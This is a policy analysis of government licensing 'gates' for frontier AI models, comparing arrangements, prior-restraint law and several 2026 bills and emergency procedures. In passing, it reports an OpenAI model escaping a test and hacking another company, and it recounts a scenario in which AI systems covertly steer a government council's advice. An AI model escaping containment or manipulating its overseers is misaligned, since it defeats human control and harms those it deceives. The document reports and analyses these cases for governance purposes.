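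The conclusion therefore depends mainly on how much a gate is assumed to add to a government's existing powers. Better AI could raise an abusive government's chance of success with or without a gate, so it would favour one side of the argument only if it widened the difference between those two chances. The calculation leaves out deaths from a disaster, which would count in favour of the gate, and the benefits lost through delay, which would count against it.

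### Five arrangements compared

The word "gate" covers arrangements that would help an abusive government to very different degrees.

| Arrangement | Who gets early access | Who can deny access | What stays secret | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | The developer and its chosen partners | The developer, or officials using other laws | Whatever the developer doesn't disclose | A legislature can add a gate later, but nobody can recall published weights |
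| Secret discretionary review | Officials and the partners they help choose | Officials, without giving reasons | Tests, criteria and perhaps refusals | A new president can end it, but outsiders may not know what to challenge |
| Statutory licence with court review | Official or approved testers | Officials, unless a court overrules them | Details that would help attackers | Courts can overturn a refusal, and the legislature can repeal the law |
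| State-run project | The government | The government | Nearly everything | Hard, because rival developers have gone |
| International body | Its inspectors, and perhaps member governments | The body, or its most powerful members | Whatever the treaty allows | Hard, because many governments must agree |

Secret review gives an abusive government much of what it would want without requiring it to own anything. It could be less dangerous than the table suggests if officials had very little time with each model and everyone else had good alternatives. The American arrangement of 2026 has come closest to this type, although it is formally voluntary.

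A statutory licence gives officials a similar power to refuse but requires them to defend its use. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering one in September 2026, with a right to challenge refusals in federal court. They had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. A milder proposal described by LawAI, a legal research organisation, would have independent companies regularly audit AI developers' safety measures under federal supervision. With audits alone, officials could not deny anyone a model, but they also could not stop the sale of a dangerous one.

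A state-run project carries the greatest risk of abuse within a single country, because it would have no competitors there. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because the merger would concentrate power, though the paper calls this judgement very uncertain. A single project would reduce the pressure on Western companies to neglect safety to win a race. It might also protect its models better from theft, although it would be a more tempting target.

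The project could promise to submit to outside checks and to let private companies sell versions of its models. But Forethought points out that the project could break these promises more easily than private companies could stop competing, because companies need customers to survive.

Adam Thierer rejects government ownership of AI companies in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He also opposes "soft" forms, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a public half-share in large AI companies and the Trump administration's reported talks about acquiring stakes. Thierer argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and uses of AI deserved support, and he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His objection is strongest where the government would own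 a company, regulate it and buy its products at the same time, and weaker against a licence with fixed tests that any developer can pass.

A state-run project would not necessarily keep private power under control either. 80,000 Hours imagines the American government merging AI development to stay ahead of China and giving company executives seats on the project's governing council. Their AI systems prepare the council's advice and quietly steer it towards the executives' aims, so the executives end up running the state that owns the project.

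An international body could stop a government from using the gate on its own against domestic opponents, provided that government could not control the body. That independence would be hard to achieve while American companies or their subsidiaries make and own most of the necessary computing power. But no electorate could vote out the officials of a body strong enough to overrule Washington, and a developer they refused would have no other country to turn to.

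## Legal limits that make a gate harder to abuse

Court review of licensing decisions protects people from officials only if the officials obey the courts. Judges have no soldiers, so a president who ignored a ruling might get away with it. Most elected leaders obey anyway, and two studies that draw on seventeenth-century England help explain why.

### Why rulers keep to rules

Charles II stopped repaying many of his debts in 1672, and his lenders could do little about it. A ruler with unlimited power has trouble making a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would leave the ruler worse off than keeping it. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that the revolution of 1688 solved this problem. After Parliament removed James II, monarchs needed its regular consent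 to raise and spend money. A 1701 law also ended the Crown's power to dismiss judges at will.

The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, because people were now willing to lend. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s. Limits on the Crown had given the state more money for its wars. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh questioned the timing, because they found that borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades and depended heavily on wars. Lenders may have wanted to see the limits hold for a generation before trusting them.

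Officials who review AI have a similar problem. They need developers to tell them about dangerous abilities early, but the Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing if their disclosures can trigger a ban. A government that could not punish companies at will might therefore learn more from them.

North and Weingast's account does not explain why later kings did not take their old powers back. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) answers that a ruler needs some people's support, and that limits hold only if citizens can agree on what counts as a breach. Suppose a ruler can survive with the support of either of two groups. Each group starts with 8. The ruler takes 3 from group A, and group B expects to lose 3 later if he succeeds. A group loses 1 by challenging him, and he backs down only if both groups do so. The numbers are invented, but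 the structure follows Weingast's.

| | B challenges | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A challenges** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 4, B gets 5 |
| **A does nothing** | A gets 5, B gets 4 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Both groups are better off if they challenge the ruler together, but neither wants to do it alone. If *p* is the chance that the other group will join in, a challenge is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 5 only if *p* is above one third. If B thinks that A deserved its punishment and that nobody else is in danger, B expects to keep its 8 by doing nothing, so it will never help.

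Weingast's main example is James II. The Tories put up with his attacks on their Whig rivals, but when he turned on the Tories too, the two parties joined forces to remove him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then set out his abuses, which gave both parties the same list of breaches to watch for.

A public standard for AI releases would work in the same way. If the law limits bans to 30 days unless there is new evidence, a rival company, a newspaper and a senator from the president's own party can all see the breach on day 31, and each knows that the others can see it too. If the standard is secret, each has to guess whether officials broke it and whether anyone else thinks so. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), the White House described its August framework in broad terms to a handful of technology companies.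 A group of organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology has asked for the remaining details in a letter, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has separately sued for them under freedom of information law.

Agreement about the rules may still not be enough. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked American voters to choose between invented candidates and found that few would abandon their own party's candidate for violating democratic principles.

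### When Americans need permission to publish

A prior restraint is a government ban on publishing something, or a requirement to get permission first. American courts tolerate prior restraints much less than punishment after publication. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Film censors had more freedom. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film but prosecuted him anyway. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and set three conditions for a censorship system:

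1. The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
2. Until the court rules, the censor may hold the film back only for a short, fixed period.
3. The court must decide promptly.

The court pointed to a New York procedure as a model, which required a hearing within a day and a decision within two days of the hearing. It reasoned that censors tend to undervalue free speech because their job is to censor, and that if going to court is too slow or difficult, the censor's decision will in practice be final. AI developers have even more reason than cinema owners did to accept a censor's decision without going to court, because a model may be outdated within months.

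These conditions may not apply fully to AI. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting dangerous models, think in *Governing AI R&D* that the US Constitution probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which nobody reads. It probably also protects text that people use a model to produce. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for models if it has enough procedural safeguards. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

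The closest precedent concerns an export licence, the same kind of tool that the government used against Fable 5. In the 1990s the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they lacked Freedman's safeguards. But the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

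In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court also held that officials do not have to meet Freedman's conditions if they ignore the content of speech. The government could argue that a test of hacking ability ignores content too. A developer would have a much stronger case if officials demanded changes to what its model tells people about politics. The law of prior restraint therefore protects better against political censorship than against a long, unexplained security review. Congress would have to write most of the limits on security reviews.

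### What each safeguard prevents

Seven safeguards would make a gate harder to abuse, and most of them cost little time in an emergency.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials choose a target first and a reason afterwards | Months to write, but none in an emergency |
| An evaluator separate from the enforcer | The official who wants a ban also writes the evidence for it | Hours or days of testing |
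| A written finding | A company gets an order by phone, and a judge has nothing to read | Hours for a short finding, days for a full one |
| Notice to the legislature | Officials and a company make a private deal | None, if notice follows the order |
| An expiry date | A temporary ban becomes a lasting threat | None at first, then staff time at each renewal |
| Appeal | Officials judge their own case | None if the ban continues during the appeal, days if a court must approve it first |
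| Equal access for other branches and the opposition | The president's agencies have better AI than the people who check them | None for a ban, but more people could leak the model |

Officials can publish their criteria for a review without revealing the tests. The Atlantic Council would let them keep technical details classified but require them to publish which abilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. But criteria go out of date and may not cover a new danger.

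The Pentagon dispute shows why it matters who does the evaluation, since the official negotiating with Anthropic also wrote the memo that called it a risk. The Atlantic Council wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body that cannot restrict models, to do the evaluation. The export control bureau could then act only on CAISI's written finding. CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director, so it would need time before it could take on this work. Separating evaluation from the power to restrict models also achieves little if one political party picks the evaluators, as Hungary's ruling party did with the country's Media Council.

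Expiry dates work best if renewal requires new evidence. Otherwise officials can reissue the same order every month, and the company still has to bargain with them.

Equal access is the least developed idea of the seven. Congress's auditors, the courts and security-cleared staff from both parties could receive a model on the same day as the intelligence agencies. They could then test officials' claims about it, and no party would have a month's lead in using it.

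### Two bills and a think tank's plan

The Atlantic Council proposed its reforms in response to the Fable 5 ban. The council doesn't sell AI models, but it takes donations from governments and companies, including technology firms. Its plan sets the strictest standard of evidence of the three, requiring a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before officials can suspend a model that the public is using.

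Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House days after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked another company. Politicians gain from acting quickly after an alarming incident, whether or not their bill would have prevented it. This bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", so OpenAI might have argued that it did not cover the company's own case. The bill is otherwise very broad. It counts as a loss of control any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe many ordinary malfunctions. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when.

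The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is more detailed. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. The largest developers would have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department, and the verifiers would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it went to two House committees on 23 July.

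| | Atlantic Council | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials can act | When a model is causing broad harm | After an incident | When a catastrophe is imminent |
| Who assesses the danger | CAISI | The department that gives the order | The department that gives the order, sometimes after a verifier's report |
| Written finding | Before any order | In a later report to Congress | Before a final order, but not before a provisional one |
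| Notice to Congress | 48 hours | No deadline | 3 days |
| Expiry | 30 days | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one |
| Appeal | Yes, with details to be decided | To the department, then an appeals court | To the department, then a court once the order is final |

Officials could renew an order under the Atlantic Council's plan with new evidence, and they could renew a final order under the FRONTIER Act with a new finding. None of these emergency procedures would give Congress, the courts or the opposition access to the model.

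### Gaps in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act partly follows Freedman. A developer can demand a hearing on a provisional order, and the government must show that adequate evidence supports it. But the Commerce Secretary, who issued the order, also decides the case. Unless the developer challenges the law itself as unconstitutional, a court can review the order only after it becomes final, which could take 45 days. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 19 days, so under this bill they could have ended before a court could review them. A complaint that officials were punishing a critic might have had to wait.

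One clause makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It covers any action with that purpose or effect, so it might apply to an informal request like the one OpenAI received in June. Officials could still avoid the clause, and restrict a model more freely, by citing a smaller danger or another reason, such as an unreliable supplier.

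The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. The bill would create no emergency power over such models and would not protect them from the export controls that officials used in June.

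Regulating companies instead of models would close this gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose covering any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, was better at programming than many larger models but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold for training compute. A company's spending is also easier to establish than the compute used to train a model, because it is hard to say what counts as training, for example when one model generates the data for another.

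After writing the paper with Ramakrishnan, Ball joined the White House science office, part of the executive branch whose powers such a law would define. He and Ramakrishnan do not say what the covered companies should have to do. Officials can easily put pressure on one company when a law covers only five to ten, so the law would have to impose the same duties on all of them. The FRONTIER Act already uses spending and revenue to decide which developers need a verifier, and it could also use them to decide which developers are subject to emergency orders.

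The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on how developers disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. A single national rule suits large developers, who would otherwise have to follow several. But state governments are among the few public bodies that a president does not control. In *Congress Should Do Something*, LawAI's Charlie Bullock (2026) wrote that an earlier draft from the same negotiations was the best federal framework so far, but he thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. State attorneys general could still receive reports under the FRONTIER Act and sue developers who break it.

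### Anthropic asks for a judge first

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The bill's danger thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. Developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

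The draft comes closest to Freedman because the Commerce Department could not block a model itself. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Such a rule would have prevented the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5.

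It could also protect a dangerous model. The draft would require the court to consider how a ban might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim adds that evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the easiest audit. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

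Anthropic had an obvious interest in its draft bill, since the government had just banned its main product. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After safety advocates objected, the company promised to revise the section on state laws. But Anthropic could still be right about the procedure despite its self-interest, and requiring a judge's approval would protect its competitors too.

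### A few hours and secret evidence

Suppose an intelligence agency learns on a Friday evening, from an informant inside a criminal group, that the group has found a way to make a newly released model shut down hospital computers and plans to use it that night. Publishing the evidence would expose the informant and teach the method to others.

The quickest solution is to call the developer, who would probably want to help. If the developer refuses or doubts the warning, the proposals lead to very different results.

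- Under the Atlantic Council's plan, CAISI might manage to write a short finding that night. But no harm has happened yet, so officials could not truthfully call it "ongoing".
- The Kill Switch Act would allow an order within minutes, but only after an incident. By then the hospitals' computers would be down.
- The FRONTIER Act would allow an immediate order without notice, provided that the model was above the threshold. Congress could receive the evidence in a classified annex. At a hearing, however, the government would have to show the developer everything it had relied on, which could expose the informant.
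- Anthropic's draft would send officials to a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in other emergencies, but a detailed case based on secret evidence might take longer.
- Regulating companies would not stop the attack unless the law also included an emergency power, though earlier audits might have found the weakness.

The FRONTIER Act is the best approach for the first night of an emergency, but it then makes the developer wait too long to go to court. A compromise could follow American surveillance law, under which the attorney general can approve an emergency wiretap on a suspected spy at once but must apply to a special court within seven days. The wiretap must end if the court refuses. An emergency order against a model could likewise lapse after a week unless a judge who had seen the secret evidence extended it.

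A serious weakness of secret courts is that they usually hear only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, all of which the court had approved. A lawyer with a security clearance could see the evidence and argue for the developer without passing the evidence on. Leaders of both parties in Congress could also see it and, without revealing it, tell the public whether officials had followed the published rules. In Weingast's model, people need to know this before they act together. An official with a grudge could still take a company's product away for a week, but would then have to defend the decision to a judge.
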